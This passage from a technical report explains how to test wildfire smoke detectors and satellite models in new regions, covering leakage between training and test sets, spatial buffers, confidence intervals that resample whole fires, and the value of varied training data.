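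The biome names can also be misleading. Experts labelled only some of the pixels in each image, and the most common label was built-up land in the Mediterranean and desert images, and snow and ice in the montane grassland images. A model trained on the Mediterranean images therefore learned a good deal about towns, so its score is only weak evidence of how well it recognises scrub.

Fuller and colleagues also looked for ways to predict how accurate a model would be after a move to a new biome. The model's average confidence explained 56 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while a measure of how similar the two biomes' images were explained 19 per cent. Neither measure needs labels from the target biome, so a team could use low confidence as an early warning. A model with high confidence would still need testing, because confidence leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

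Pretraining helped more when models were tested outside the biome they were trained on. The pretrained models beat the others by an average of 3.3 points on their training biome and 6.5 points on other biomes.

### Gaps between biomes in current models

In *FairRSFM*, Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether three much larger pretrained models work equally well across biomes. They combined the 14 biomes into six groups and trained a small model on top of each pretrained network, leaving the network itself unchanged. The table gives results for three of their four datasets. The scores are macro F1 for the first two and average IoU for crop types, all in per cent.

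| Dataset | Biome group (test images) | Prithvi-EO-2.0 | SatMAE | DOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-EuroSAT, land cover | Strongly seasonal forest (724) | 89.0 | 94.0 | 89.9 |
| | Grassland and scrub (239) | 86.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| | Dense forest with weak seasons (25) | 84.6 | 74.5 | 79.9 |
| m-BigEarthNet, land cover | Strongly seasonal forest (535) | 59.7 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| | Grassland and scrub (336) | 46.0 | 41.3 | 37.9 |
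| | Dense forest with weak seasons (14) | 61.1 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| m-SA-Crop-Type | Grassland and scrub (875) | 28.6 | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| | Dry and bare land (124) | 18.5 | 18.1 | 19.9 |

SatMAE's score of 74.5 on dense forest marks the most striking gap, but it is one of the least reliable results because it comes from 25 images. If those images covered five classes and one class had only one image, misclassifying it would lower macro F1 by at least 20 points. When the researchers trained SatMAE with Group DRO instead, its score on the same images rose to 94.9, a change that could come from a handful of images.

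The gap between seasonal forest and grassland on m-BigEarthNet is more convincing, because it is between 9 and 14 points for all three models and the smaller group has 336 images. The gap on dry and bare land is also consistent. Neither gap measures transfer loss, because the small models trained on images from every group in the test. The training set for crop types had only 358 images from dry land, compared with 2,640 from grassland and scrub, and dry-land crops may also be harder to tell apart.

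Hossain and colleagues tried three ways to narrow the gaps, and none worked best in every test. One method removes the directions in an embedding that distinguish the biomes. With Prithvi-EO-2.0, it raised the worst group's score on m-BigEarthNet from 46.1 to 50.3, but on the fourth dataset, which covers all six groups, it lowered the worst group's score from 33.8 to 30.6. The researchers suggest that differences between biomes may contain useful information about land cover, which this method removes.

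### What applies to fire detection

Holding out whole cameras for testing also suits smoke detectors, because most of them watch a fixed scene too. It avoids the inflated scores that the PyroNear team suspected in Nemo. Extra images from the same ten camera traps helped only a little, so thousands more frames from one tower may also add little. Tests with smoke would have to confirm this, because plumes vary more from day to day than coyotes do.

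The two-stage method used for camera traps, in which one model finds the animal and another identifies the species from a crop, is harder to apply to smoke. An animal hides the ground behind it, but thin smoke is see-through, so a crop of a plume still contains the unfamiliar hillside. Finding the smoke is also most of the task, whereas a camera-trap detector leaves the harder question of species to the second stage. The PyroNear team's two-step video detector, for instance, found smoke sooner on only one of two sets of fires.

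The Idaho team's method for removing false detections could discard real smoke detections if used on a fire tower. In animal detection, something that stays in the same place for many frames is probably a rock, but the base of a growing smoke plume stays in the same place too.

An unseen species in camera-trap images is roughly equivalent to an unfamiliar smoke look-alike in wildfire detection, such as dust from a type of farming that the source region lacks. The detector needs examples of the dust labelled as smoke-free, but it doesn't need a name for it. Accuracy on animal images doesn't measure how often such false alarms would occur, because nearly all of a fire camera's images contain no smoke.

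A table of source and target biomes for burned-area mapping would fill the gap that existing studies leave for savanna and boreal fires. Its ranking of biomes may differ from the one in the land-cover table, because a land-cover model has to recognise what grows in a place, while a burned-area model can compare images from before and after a fire. For example, desert was among the hardest targets for land cover, but a burn there could be easy to map if the shrubs were dense enough to leave a clear scar.

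Whether a large outside dataset beats a small local one also depends on the task. It did with the wilderness photographs, and it plausibly would for recognising smoke or burn scars, but it did not in the Greek and Spanish tests of predicting which land would burn.

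## Designing a test that predicts performance in the new region

To test a model in a new region, a team states the claim it wants to test, chooses which images to withhold from training, fixes the alarm threshold and other settings, scores the model, and calculates how much the score could vary by chance. It should take the first three steps before it sees any results from the target region. Otherwise it can adjust them, even unintentionally, until the model passes.

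### Stating the claim

A test needs a specific claim, because "works in Australia" is too vague to check. The team near Canberra could test whether the detector finds the smoke in at least 80 per cent of frames that show a fire up to 15 km away, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The claim would cover fixed cameras in the surrounding eucalypt forest, by day and in summer. At one picture a minute, that rate allows about 1.4 false alarms per camera per 24 hours of images.

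Leaving difficult images out of a test limits the conditions its scores cover. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) presented a smoke detector, SmokeyNet, and a collection of Californian images, FIgLib. Before training, the researchers removed 45 of the 315 fire sequences, including 19 night fires, 10 sequences in black and white, and 16 with questionable smoke. Their scores therefore apply to daytime colour images with definite smoke and don't measure how the detector performs at night.

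### Splitting by image, fire, camera, region or biome

The meaning of a good score depends on what the team kept whole when it divided the images into training and test sets.

| Unit kept whole | What the model may have seen in training | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The same plume a minute earlier | It can label missing frames from known fires |
| Fire | Other fires from the same camera | It can find new fires on known cameras |
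| Camera | The same vegetation, weather and look-alikes | It will work on new cameras in the source region |
| Region | Similar vegetation in other regions | It will work in regions like the one held out |
| Biome | Only other biomes | It can cope with that new class of vegetation |

Splitting a dataset by image can cause leakage, where a model scores well by recognising scenes from its training data. The PyroNear team suspected this problem in Nemo, and Dewangan and colleagues criticised an earlier FIgLib test for it. In that test, Govil and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.89. SmokeyNet scored about 0.83 on both measures. But Govil and colleagues tested on only 250 hand-selected images, and some came from the same fire sequences as their roughly 8,500 training images, with as little as ten minutes between them. The hillside and the light barely change in that time,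 even if the plume changes a great deal. Dewangan and colleagues concluded that the earlier scores may be too high.

Govil and colleagues also ran their detector on 65 live cameras for nine days. Only 21 per cent of its notifications showed smoke from real fires. Leakage could explain part of the gap between this figure and the test scores, but so could the rarity of smoke on live cameras, which lowers precision.

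The gap between 0.91 and 0.83 doesn't measure leakage either, because the models and the test images differed. To measure leakage, a team has to train the same model twice and change only the split. *Satellite-derived bathymetry of Arabian Gulf ports under leakage-free validation* (2026), a study that estimates water depth from satellite images, includes this kind of control.

For SmokeyNet, Dewangan and colleagues kept each image sequence whole, using 144 for training, 64 for tuning and 62 for testing. The same camera could appear in more than one set, so the test measures performance on new fires but not on new cameras. Each sequence comes from a single camera, so one fire can appear in several sequences. Judging by the file names, at least two test sequences show the same fire, on 6 August 2020, from different cameras. A team that splits by camera should therefore remove from the training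 set any fire that a test camera also recorded.

If a fire burns across the dividing date, splitting the data by date can put its early days in training and its later days in the test. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which forecasts wildfire smoke pollution, warns of this because a fire can last for months.

### Blocks and buffers

A random split of satellite pixels causes leakage too. Researchers usually address this by assigning whole blocks of land to either training or testing, as in the tests on Greek and Spanish fires. They often also leave a buffer between the two sets by discarding training pixels within a set distance of any test pixel. The bathymetry study used blocks 450 metres wide and a buffer of 225 metres.

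A buffer should be wide enough for the area the model takes in at once. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose the width without considering this. Suppose a burned-area model receives patches of 256 by 256 pixels at 10 metres per pixel, so that each patch is 2.56 km wide. If a training patch is centred 225 metres due east of a test patch, the two share 91 per cent of their ground. They stop overlapping only when their centres are at least 2.56 km apart, either east–west or north–south.

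Buffers also remove training data, which can lower the score even without leakage. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) separates the two effects. For each buffer width up to 30 km, the researchers also trained a control model with the same number of forest parcels removed at random. If the buffered model scores lower than the control, the difference comes from losing nearby examples.

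Researchers disagree about when to use spatial blocks. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that random splits often overestimate a map's accuracy, while spatial splits can underestimate it. If labelled points are spread across the area to be mapped, most of the map is close to a training point, so a test far from any training point is harder than the real task. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports scores from both random and spatial splits and treats them as bounds on the true performance.

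Those bounds don't hold for a region with no training labels, because both scores come from places close to the training data. For example, the TESSERA probes for Greek and Spanish fires did much worse when trained on other fires than when trained on separate blocks around the same fire. Stark and colleagues conclude that the score from blocks within a region doesn't predict accuracy in a new one, and that every such study should also report a score from a held-out region.

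### Training inside the region, outside it and everywhere

A test on a held-out region is more informative when the score can be compared with that of a model trained on data from that region. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026) estimated the mass of vegetation per hectare from satellite data. For each target region, they trained one copy of a model on that region alone, one on all the other regions and one on all regions together. They tested all three on the same images from the target region, which came from 100 km squares excluded from training.

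They repeated this with three sets of inputs: ordinary satellite data and maps, AlphaEarth embeddings, and AlphaEarth embeddings with added land cover, terrain and location. The table gives the root mean squared error in tonnes per hectare. Lower is better, so the subtraction for transfer loss is reversed.

| Target region and inputs | Trained on target region | Trained on other regions | Trained on all regions | Transfer loss |
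|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, ordinary data | 31.42 | 40.79 | 31.47 | 9.37 |
| Africa, AlphaEarth | 29.17 | 35.08 | 29.21 | 5.91 |
| Africa, AlphaEarth with additions | 29.13 | 33.72 | 29.24 | 4.59 |
| South America, ordinary data | 28.85 | 42.40 | 27.77 | 13.55 |
| South America, AlphaEarth | 25.62 | 32.05 | 25.61 | 6.43 |
| South America, AlphaEarth with additions | 25.56 | 32.02 | 25.62 | 6.46 |
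| South Asia, ordinary data | 77.17 | 79.28 | 73.65 | 2.11 |
| South Asia, AlphaEarth | 69.44 | 99.34 | 69.75 | 29.90 |
| South Asia, AlphaEarth with additions | 69.50 | 80.85 | 70.49 | 11.35 |

Good transfer to two held-out regions is weak evidence that a model will transfer well to a third. In Africa and South America, transfer loss was much smaller with AlphaEarth embeddings than with ordinary data. In South Asia, AlphaEarth alone gave the best result of the three input sets when the model was trained locally, but the worst when it was trained elsewhere. The extra error was confined to forests with high biomass. The researchers checked whether land cover, terrain, unusual embeddings or the way the labels convert height to biomass could explain it, but none did.

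These results also cover less of the world than the region names suggest, since all the African data came from Ghana and Tanzania. AlphaEarth had been pretrained on images from around the world, so only the smaller model on top of it was new to each region. Results varied by no more than 0.31 across repeated training runs, but that figure reflects randomness in training and doesn't show how well the model would do in another country, such as Mozambique.

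Some fire datasets now come with held-out regions. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (2026) adds them to a dataset for predicting how fires spread, which originally tested models on the three regions that supplied the training fires. The new test leaves each region out of training in turn and compares the result with the ordinary score for the same region, because some regions are harder than others.

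A model moved to a new region usually faces a new year as well, and a test can measure the effects of the two changes separately. *DailyWildfireCAN* (2026), a Canadian fire-spread dataset, has one test set for an unseen year in known regions, another for unseen regions in known years, and a third for unseen regions in an unseen year. It excludes fires within 50 km of the held-out regions from training.

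*Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* (2026) trains on 2,298 fires and tests on 1,522 from a held-out biome group, boreal and tundra. It also describes a split between earlier and later years. Applying both splits would exclude early fires in the held-out biomes and recent fires elsewhere, yet the training and test sets together contain all of the roughly 3,800 fires. It is therefore unclear how much the test measures a change of year as well as a change of biome.

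### Two tests that support narrower claims

Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues trained fire-spread models on simulated fires in Rectoret, an area of Catalonia, then applied them without further training to Pedriza, a mountainous area near Madrid (*Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations*, 2026). Their custom U-Net's Dice loss, an error measure that is 0 for a perfect match, rose from 0.469 to 0.637.

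This test changes the scale as well as the region, because the Rectoret maps have 2-metre cells and the Pedriza maps have 10-metre cells. A patch of 128 by 128 cells therefore covers 25 times as much ground in Pedriza. The researchers state that they can't separate the effects of the two changes. Further training on Pedriza lowered the U-Net's loss to 0.481, so the model could adjust, but it's unclear whether it adjusted to the new region, the new scale or both.

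Converting the Rectoret maps to 10-metre cells would remove the difference in scale. But the area is only 3 km wide, so the converted map would fit just four non-overlapping patches. Lawenda and colleagues say a proper test needs a second region mapped at 2 metres, and more regions after that.

Test sites can also be far from the training images but still in regions the model was trained on. In *Sub-Meter Canopy Height Synthesis from Sentinel-2 via Anchored Residual Flow*, Ndegwa, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate tree height across 69 ecoregions of the United States. Its average error was 2.83 metres on the main test images, some of which may lie close to training images, and 2.62 metres on 9,041 other images, all more than 5 km from any image in the main dataset.

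The two test sets cover different mixes of land, so the lower error doesn't mean that the model improved with distance. Error by ecoregion ranged from 0.12 metres in the Mojave Desert, where there is almost nothing to measure, to 6.30 metres in the Klamath Mountains. Adding desert images would lower the average even if the model stayed the same. Both test sets came from ecoregions in the training data, so the result supports claims only about new sites in those ecoregions. The researchers had left five ecoregions out of the dataset, including Oregon's Willamette Valley, but did not test the model in them.

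Ndegwa and colleagues tested a second version of the model abroad, on four images each from British Columbia, Norway and New Zealand. The average errors were 3.62, 5.43 and 11.88 metres, respectively. New Zealand's tall forests were clearly a problem, but the researchers say these samples are too small to establish how well the model transfers.

### Fixing the settings and scoring the model

The team should record the alarm threshold, the model version and every image preparation step, because even a step that seems minor can matter on a new camera. For example, SmokeyNet cuts off the top quarter of each image to avoid false alarms from clouds. On the Californian cameras this removes only sky well above the horizon, but on a camera tilted further down it could remove a distant plume.

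If the team wants to set the threshold with local images, those images must come from different fires than the ones used for testing. With 30 local fires, it could use 10 to set the threshold and 20 to score the detector. The score would then measure the detector after local tuning, and the test would no longer count as a held-out region test. Once the team changes the model in response to the score, it needs new test fires. When Dewangan and colleagues considered adding SmokeyNet's false alarms to its training data, they noted that they would have to divide their test set and leave one half untouched.

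The team should also decide beforehand how to average the results. In the tree-height study, the model had a lower error than Meta's when every image counted equally (2.83 versus 2.90 metres), but a slightly higher error when every ecoregion counted equally (3.32 versus 3.27 metres). For smoke, counting each frame equally gives long fires more weight than counting each fire equally does.

### Why the sample size is the number of fires

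How much a test can show depends on the number of fires or cameras it includes, because frames of the same fire aren't independent. If the smoke is hard to see against the hillside, the detector may miss it in every frame. The smoke test in *AI4Fire* has 224 images from 28 camera sequences, but they cover only 17 fires.

Suppose the Canberra team tests its detector on 20 fires, with 40 smoke frames each. The detector finds the smoke in 560 of the 800 frames, so recall is 0.70. These are the invented numbers of frames found for each fire, in descending order:

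40, 40, 39, 38, 38, 37, 36, 36, 35, 34, 33, 32, 28, 26, 24, 18, 16, 8, 2, 0

If the team treated all 800 frames as independent, it would calculate a 95 per cent interval of about 0.67 to 0.73. That is far too narrow, because the results differ so much between fires. The team can get a more realistic interval with a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 20 fires at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it. Some fires will appear more than once and others not at all.
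2. Take all the frames of every fire drawn and calculate recall.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95 per cent.

For these fires, the range is about 0.56 to 0.83. It tends to be slightly too narrow when there are few fires, so *AI4Fire* widened its intervals by 11.5 per cent. That matches a common correction, which multiplies the width by

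√(n / (n − 1)) × t / 1.96

where n is the number of fires and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 fires the correction is 9.6 per cent, which widens the interval to about 0.54 to 0.84. The team had claimed a recall of at least 0.80, and this test neither confirms that nor rules it out.

The 800 frames give only about as much information as 42 independent ones, and filming the same fires for longer would barely help. The team would need about 155 fires to estimate recall to within 0.05, if the fires varied as much as these do.

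Other studies have found the same problem with intervals that ignore groups. When Ndegwa and colleagues resampled whole ecoregions instead of single images, the interval for one comparison roughly doubled in width. In the simulated medical data of *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026), intervals that treated every record as independent contained the true value about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for intervals that grouped records by person. But grouping doesn't make an interval reliable when the sample is very small. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that a narrow interval from five groups may only mean that those five happened to be similar.

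An agency may care more about whether the detector finds each fire at all, and here it found 19 of 20 in at least one frame. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works reasonably well with small samples, gives a range of 0.76 to 0.99 for the share of fires found. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the same formula with the number of groups as the sample size when the individual results are no longer available. If the detector had found all 20 fires, every bootstrap resample would give 1.00, so the team would need to use the bound on missed fires given in the section on trials.

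To calculate a confidence interval for transfer loss, the team should repeatedly resample the test fires, score the source-trained and local models on each resample, and take the difference between their scores. This usually gives a narrower interval than calculating one for each model and comparing them, because a fire that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. For false alarms, the team should resample by camera or by day, since one foggy morning can produce hundreds of similar errors.

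None of these intervals applies to other regions. Twenty fires near Canberra can show how the detector might do on the next fires there, but not how much its recall would vary across Australia, because they all come from one region.

### Matching plume size and distance

A test on a held-out region measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the regions. To better isolate the effect of vegetation, the team can compare fires that are similar in other ways, starting with their distance from the camera. According to *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), 49.8 per cent of 817 Californian ignitions in 2024 were within 10 km of a camera in the ALERTCalifornia network, and 92.8 per cent were within 32 km. A test limited to fires within 10 km would therefore leave out about half of the fires such a network has to detect.

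In this invented example, the Californian detector has slightly lower recall in Australia at every distance, but the Australian test set also has many more distant fires.

| Distance | Recall, California | Recall, Australia | Share of Californian frames | Share of Australian frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 km | 0.95 | 0.92 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 to 15 km | 0.85 | 0.80 | 35% | 35% |
| 15 to 30 km | 0.55 | 0.50 | 15% | 50% |

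Overall recall is 0.855 in California and 0.668 in Australia, a drop of 0.187. To match the distances, the team multiplies each Californian recall by the Australian share for that distance and adds the results:

0.15 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.715

With the same mix of distances, the drop is 0.047. The other 0.140 comes from the larger share of distant fires. The team can make the same comparison using plume size, measured as a share of the image, or combinations of size and distance. With 20 fires, it can use only two or three groups, because each needs several fires.

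Matching on plume size can also hide part of the effect of vegetation. If eucalypt fires produce larger plumes than chaparral fires at the same distance, the matched comparison removes that difference. It then mainly measures the effects of the background and how the smoke looks, so the team should report the unmatched result too.

A team can also test the effect of fire size separately. *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery* (2026) trains models on small fires and tests them on fires of similar and different sizes. A smoke detection team could do the same with Californian images alone to see how much recall falls when only plume size changes. It could also compare detection of grass and forest fires seen by the same cameras, at similar distances and in similar weather, which keeps the equipment and country the same while the vegetation changes.

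### Checklist for reading a test report

- **Claim:** Look for the place, season, time of day and maximum distance. Check which images the testers left out.
- **Split:** Find out whether they kept images, fires, cameras or regions whole. "Unseen images" may come from fires in the training data.
- **Overlap:** Compare camera names, dates and fire names in the training and test sets. For satellite models, compare the buffer with the width of the model's input patch.
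- **Pretraining:** Check whether a pretrained part of the model had already seen the target region.
- **Other changes:** Compare map resolution, camera type, plume size and labelling rules between the two regions.
- **Tuning:** Ask when the testers chose the threshold, on which images, and how many times they scored the model.
- **Reference:** Look for a locally trained model scored on the same test images. Without one, a drop in score is not a transfer loss.
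- **Sample size:** Count the fires and cameras, and check that the interval comes from resampling those units. A "±" from repeated training runs measures something else.
- **Breakdown:** Look for recall and false alarm rate by region, distance and vegetation, with the number of fires in each group.

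## Choosing training data that covers the new region

A team with a fixed budget can label more images from places it already covers or add new places. Camera-trap results suggest that adding places works better, since extra images from the same ten cameras barely helped at new cameras. For smoke, the closest test comes from the MultiNatSmoke collection.

### Where the MultiNatSmoke images come from

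Li and colleagues gathered 70,818 images and outlined the smoke in them pixel by pixel. Their own Australian images, called AusSmoke, make up just over a fifth of the collection.

| Country | Dataset | Source of the images | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AusSmoke | Tower and handheld cameras, fire managers, detection cameras | 15,248 |
| United States | FIgLib | Fixed cameras in Southern California | 12,435 |
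| Vietnam | WSDataset | Rotating cameras in Lam Dong Province | 11,539 |
| Brazil | D-Fire | Staged fires and surveillance cameras in Belo Horizonte, among others | 10,525 |
| Thailand | FireSpot | A project with three municipalities in Chiang Mai | 2,817 with smoke |
| Croatia | FESB-MLID | Photographs of Mediterranean landscapes | 400 |
| Finland | Boreal Forest Fire | Drones above four planned burns | Not stated |
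| China | Forest Fire | Lookout-tower cameras and drones | Not stated |

The four largest datasets hold 49,747 images by the paper's own counts, or 70 per cent of the total, although its text gives a figure of more than 54,000. The Brazilian figure of 10,525 may include images without smoke, because the paper lists only 5,867 smoke images for D-Fire.

The researchers labelled the images themselves. They used the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that can trace the object inside a box, to turn existing boxes into outlines. They then trained FoSp, a network designed for smoke, on the outlines they had and used it to label the remaining images. In further rounds of training, they checked the automatic outlines by hand and removed or redrew poor ones.

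The test images went through the same process, so software drew many of the outlines that serve as correct answers. FoSp is also one of the seven models the researchers compared, which may give it a small advantage.

### Five thousand images from one country or several

To test the effect of variety separately from volume, Li and colleagues drew about 5,000 images at random from MultiNatSmoke, excluding its Australian and Finnish images. They trained one copy of SegFormer, a general-purpose outlining network, on this subset and another on SmokeSeg, whose 6,144 images all come from the United States. Both copies then outlined smoke in the Australian and Finnish images, which is close to a test on held-out regions.

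| Test images | Measure | Trained on US images | Trained on images from several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | F1 | 0.560 | 0.635 |
| Australian | IoU | 0.393 | 0.470 |
| Finnish | F1 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| Finnish | IoU | 0.728 | 0.788 |

The multi-country copy did better on both test sets. All four scores count pixels, so they measure how well each copy outlined the smoke, not how many fires it would have raised an alarm for or how often it would have raised a false one.

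The Finnish scores are higher mainly because the plumes are bigger. The paper also reports the mean squared error, which is roughly the share of pixels that a copy misclassified. Together with F1, this implies that smoke fills about a fifth of an average Finnish image but less than 1 per cent of an average Australian one.

Plume size may also explain part of the gain on the Finnish images. Only 11.9 per cent of SmokeSeg images show large smoke, which Li and colleagues define as smoke covering more than 2.5 per cent of the image. The share is about 29 per cent in MultiNatSmoke without its Australian part, although excluding the Finnish images too would change that by an unknown amount. Training on large plumes could have improved results on the drone footage regardless of vegetation.

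The multi-country copy scored 0.075 higher on the Australian images, even though plume size should have favoured the SmokeSeg copy. Small smoke is nearly as common in SmokeSeg as in the Australian images, but it appears in only about 54 per cent of the rest of MultiNatSmoke. The Australian result is therefore the better evidence for varied training data, because plume size does not explain the gain.

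It isn't evidence for variety of vegetation alone, because several other things differed between the two training sets:

- **Cameras:** SmokeSeg comes mainly from one network of fixed cameras, while the subset includes rotating cameras, surveillance cameras and drones.
- **Fires:** SmokeSeg has many frames from each fire sequence. A random draw from a much larger collection probably includes more separate fires.
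- **Labels:** SmokeSeg kept its original outlines. Most of the subset got its outlines from the same process as the Australian test images, so that copy may have learned to draw edges the way the test expected.

The researchers also did not train a copy on 5,000 Australian images, so we can't tell whether 0.635 is close to what local data would achieve or far below it. They report one run for each training set, from one random draw. The gap of 0.075 is probably too large to come from training randomness alone, but we can be less sure of the 0.039 gap on Finnish images, especially as all those images come from four burns.

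### More images from the same sources

Li and colleagues also trained SegFormer on growing shares of the full training set and tested each copy on the collection's ordinary test images.

| Share of training set | Images | IoU, all test images | IoU, small smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11,947 | 0.698 | 0.553 |
| 40% | 23,894 | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| 60% | 35,841 | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| 80% | 47,788 | 0.727 | 0.606 |
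| 100% | 59,735 | 0.735 | 0.617 |

Training on five times as many images raised IoU by 0.036, and about two-thirds of that gain came from the first doubling. IoU for small smoke rose more, by 0.064. It dipped between 40 and 60 per cent of the training images, so differences of less than 0.01 may be noise.

If the 20 per cent sample was random, it already included images from nearly every country and probably most of the fires. The later steps would then have added mostly similar images, which is a likely reason for the small gains. The test images also came from the same datasets, and the paper gives no rule for keeping frames of one fire together when splitting images into training and test sets.

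The gain of 0.077 in IoU from variety, on Australian images, isn't directly comparable with the gain of 0.036 from volume, because only the variety test used countries missing from the training data. Extra volume might help more, or less, in an unseen country. To compare the two directly, a team could train four models, on 1,000 or 5,000 images from either one country or five, and test them all on the same held-out country. It would need to repeat each training run several times and keep the camera types and number of images per fire the same.

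Until someone does that, the evidence favours variety but is not conclusive. The PyroNear team made a similar choice for its 2024 dataset, keeping about seven images per fire because near-identical frames from long fires unbalanced the data and hurt the detector. This left only 3,292 images, yet the detector trained on them had the highest average score of the six in the cross-dataset test.

### PyroNear's combined training set

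The PyroNear team also trained a detector on all six of its datasets combined. The table compares the combined detector's F1 on each test set with the F1 of the detector trained only on the matching dataset.

| Test set | Matching dataset only | All six datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiForMankind | 0.817 | 0.916 | 0.099 |
| Fuego | 0.721 | 0.880 | 0.159 |
| PyroNear | 0.601 | 0.658 | 0.057 |
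| Nemo | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.001 |
| SmokeFrames-2.4k | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.044 |
| SmokeFrames-50k | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.009 |

The combined detector did at least as well on every test set, and *A Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection Using Sequential Data* reports that the 2025 version also gives better overall results when used alongside other public datasets. A team that already has some local images therefore has good reason to try adding outside ones. The team should still check the result, because outside pixels made the local model worse in the prediction tests on Greek and Spanish fires.

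These scores don't predict performance in a new region, because every test set had a matching training set in the mixture. The largest gains may also be partly due to leakage. According to Li and colleagues, AiForMankind's labels are for FIgLib images. If Fuego has frames from the same cameras, a fire in one dataset's test set could be in the other's training set. The team reports removing overlap only between Nemo and SmokeFrames. It also could not separate training fires from test fires within Nemo or the SmokeFrames datasets.

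Testing the model on datasets it wasn't trained on would require six more training runs, each leaving out one dataset and any fires it shares with the others. Leaving out one country at a time would be even better.

### Finding the gaps before paying for labels

Before labelling anything, a team can tabulate the ecoregion, season, distance to the fire and any look-alikes in view for each image it has, then count separate fires as well as images. The counts below are invented for a Californian training set and cameras near Canberra.

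| Condition in the target region | Fires in training set | Smoke-free images in training set | Cheapest source of more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eucalypt forest within 15 km | 0 | 0 | Planned burns; the new cameras |
| Eucalypt forest at 15 to 30 km | 0 | 0 | A second camera farther from the same burns |
| Dry summer grass | 14 | 2,600 | None needed yet |
| Morning fog | 1 | 90 | The new cameras in cool months |
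| Harvest dust | 0 | 15 | The new cameras during harvest |

Five ecoregions, four seasons, three distances and six look-alikes make 360 combinations, and any dataset will have no examples of most of them. The team only needs to collect examples of combinations that are common in the target region or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as distant smoke in hot, windy weather.

A table like this covers only the differences that someone thought to list. The team can look for others by measuring how far each target image lies from the training data. The dissimilarity index of Meyer and Pebesma (2021), from *Predicting into unknown space?*, does this for models that make maps from measurements such as rainfall and elevation. Each measurement is first put on a common scale and multiplied by its importance to the model. The index for a new point is then:

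DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between all pairs of training points

An index of 0 means that the new point is identical to a training point. To choose a cut-off, the team calculates the same index for each training point, using its distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation group. In cross-validation, a model trains on all groups but one and is tested on the one left out. The cut-off is the largest index among the training points, ignoring values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The area of applicability is everywhere with an index at or below the cut-off. The model's average error there should be about the same as in cross-validation.

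Suppose the training data have three points, one each for Californian chaparral, French scrub and Chilean pine, and each point forms its own group. The scaled distances are 0.9 from chaparral to scrub, 1.2 from chaparral to pine and 1.5 from scrub to pine, which average 1.2.

| Point | Distance to nearest training point | DI |
|---|---|---|
| Chaparral | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| French scrub | 0.9 | 0.75 |
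| Chilean pine | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Target: eucalypts in clear air | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Target: eucalypts in fog | 1.8 | 1.50 |

None of the training values is an outlier, so the cut-off is 1.00. The clear eucalypt scene falls inside the area of applicability and the foggy one falls outside, so the team should collect foggy images first.

The team should keep all frames from the same fire or camera in one group, as it would when splitting data for a test. If frames from one fire end up in different groups, each frame will have a near-duplicate in another group, which makes the cut-off very small.

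Distances between raw pixels mean little, because moving a plume a few pixels changes many values but hardly changes the scene. A team would instead first convert the images to embeddings with a pretrained network and compare those. Embeddings usually come without importance weights, and with hundreds of numbers per image, most distances tend to be similar. If smoke fills less than 0.5 per cent of the image, the embedding will mostly describe the hillside, so an unusual plume may go unnoticed. If the embedding comes from the smoke detector itself, it may not separate dust from smoke, which is the gap the team needs to find.

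The index also measures only a change in p(x). Two images can have almost the same embedding but need different labels, as with leafless trees after a fire and in a dry season. A model can also work well despite a large distance, as burned-area models trained in the United States did on another continent. In the land-cover test across 14 biomes, image similarity predicted accuracy poorly. The index is therefore better for choosing which images to inspect than for deciding whether a detector is ready. A person could look through the 100 target images with the highest values in under an hour and note what they have in common.

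### Smoke-free images

A camera in the target region can supply smoke-free images as soon as it is running, even if nothing burns for months. At one picture a minute, it produces 1,440 a day, but most are nearly identical. It is more useful to keep a few per day, spread over different hours and weather, and add those on which the current detector raises a false alarm, as the PyroNear team did. The Nemo dataset also includes smoke-free images added to reduce false alarms, according to Dataset Ninja.

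Someone has to check these images against fire records and, where possible, by eye, because labelling a faint plume "no smoke" trains the detector to miss the early fires it is meant to detect.

Adding only smoke-free images from the target region carries another risk. If all the eucalypt images in the training set are smoke-free and all the smoke is over chaparral, a detector can learn that eucalypts mean no smoke. It would then raise few false alarms near Canberra but might miss real fires there. The team should therefore check recall on local smoke before trusting a drop in false alarms, and try to get images of each important background both with and without smoke.

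Because AusSmoke has only frames from periods of active burning, a team training a model that gives one answer for the whole image would need another source of smoke-free frames from the same cameras. Changing the share of smoke-free images also changes the model's confidence scores, so the team has to choose the alarm threshold again.

### Planned burns

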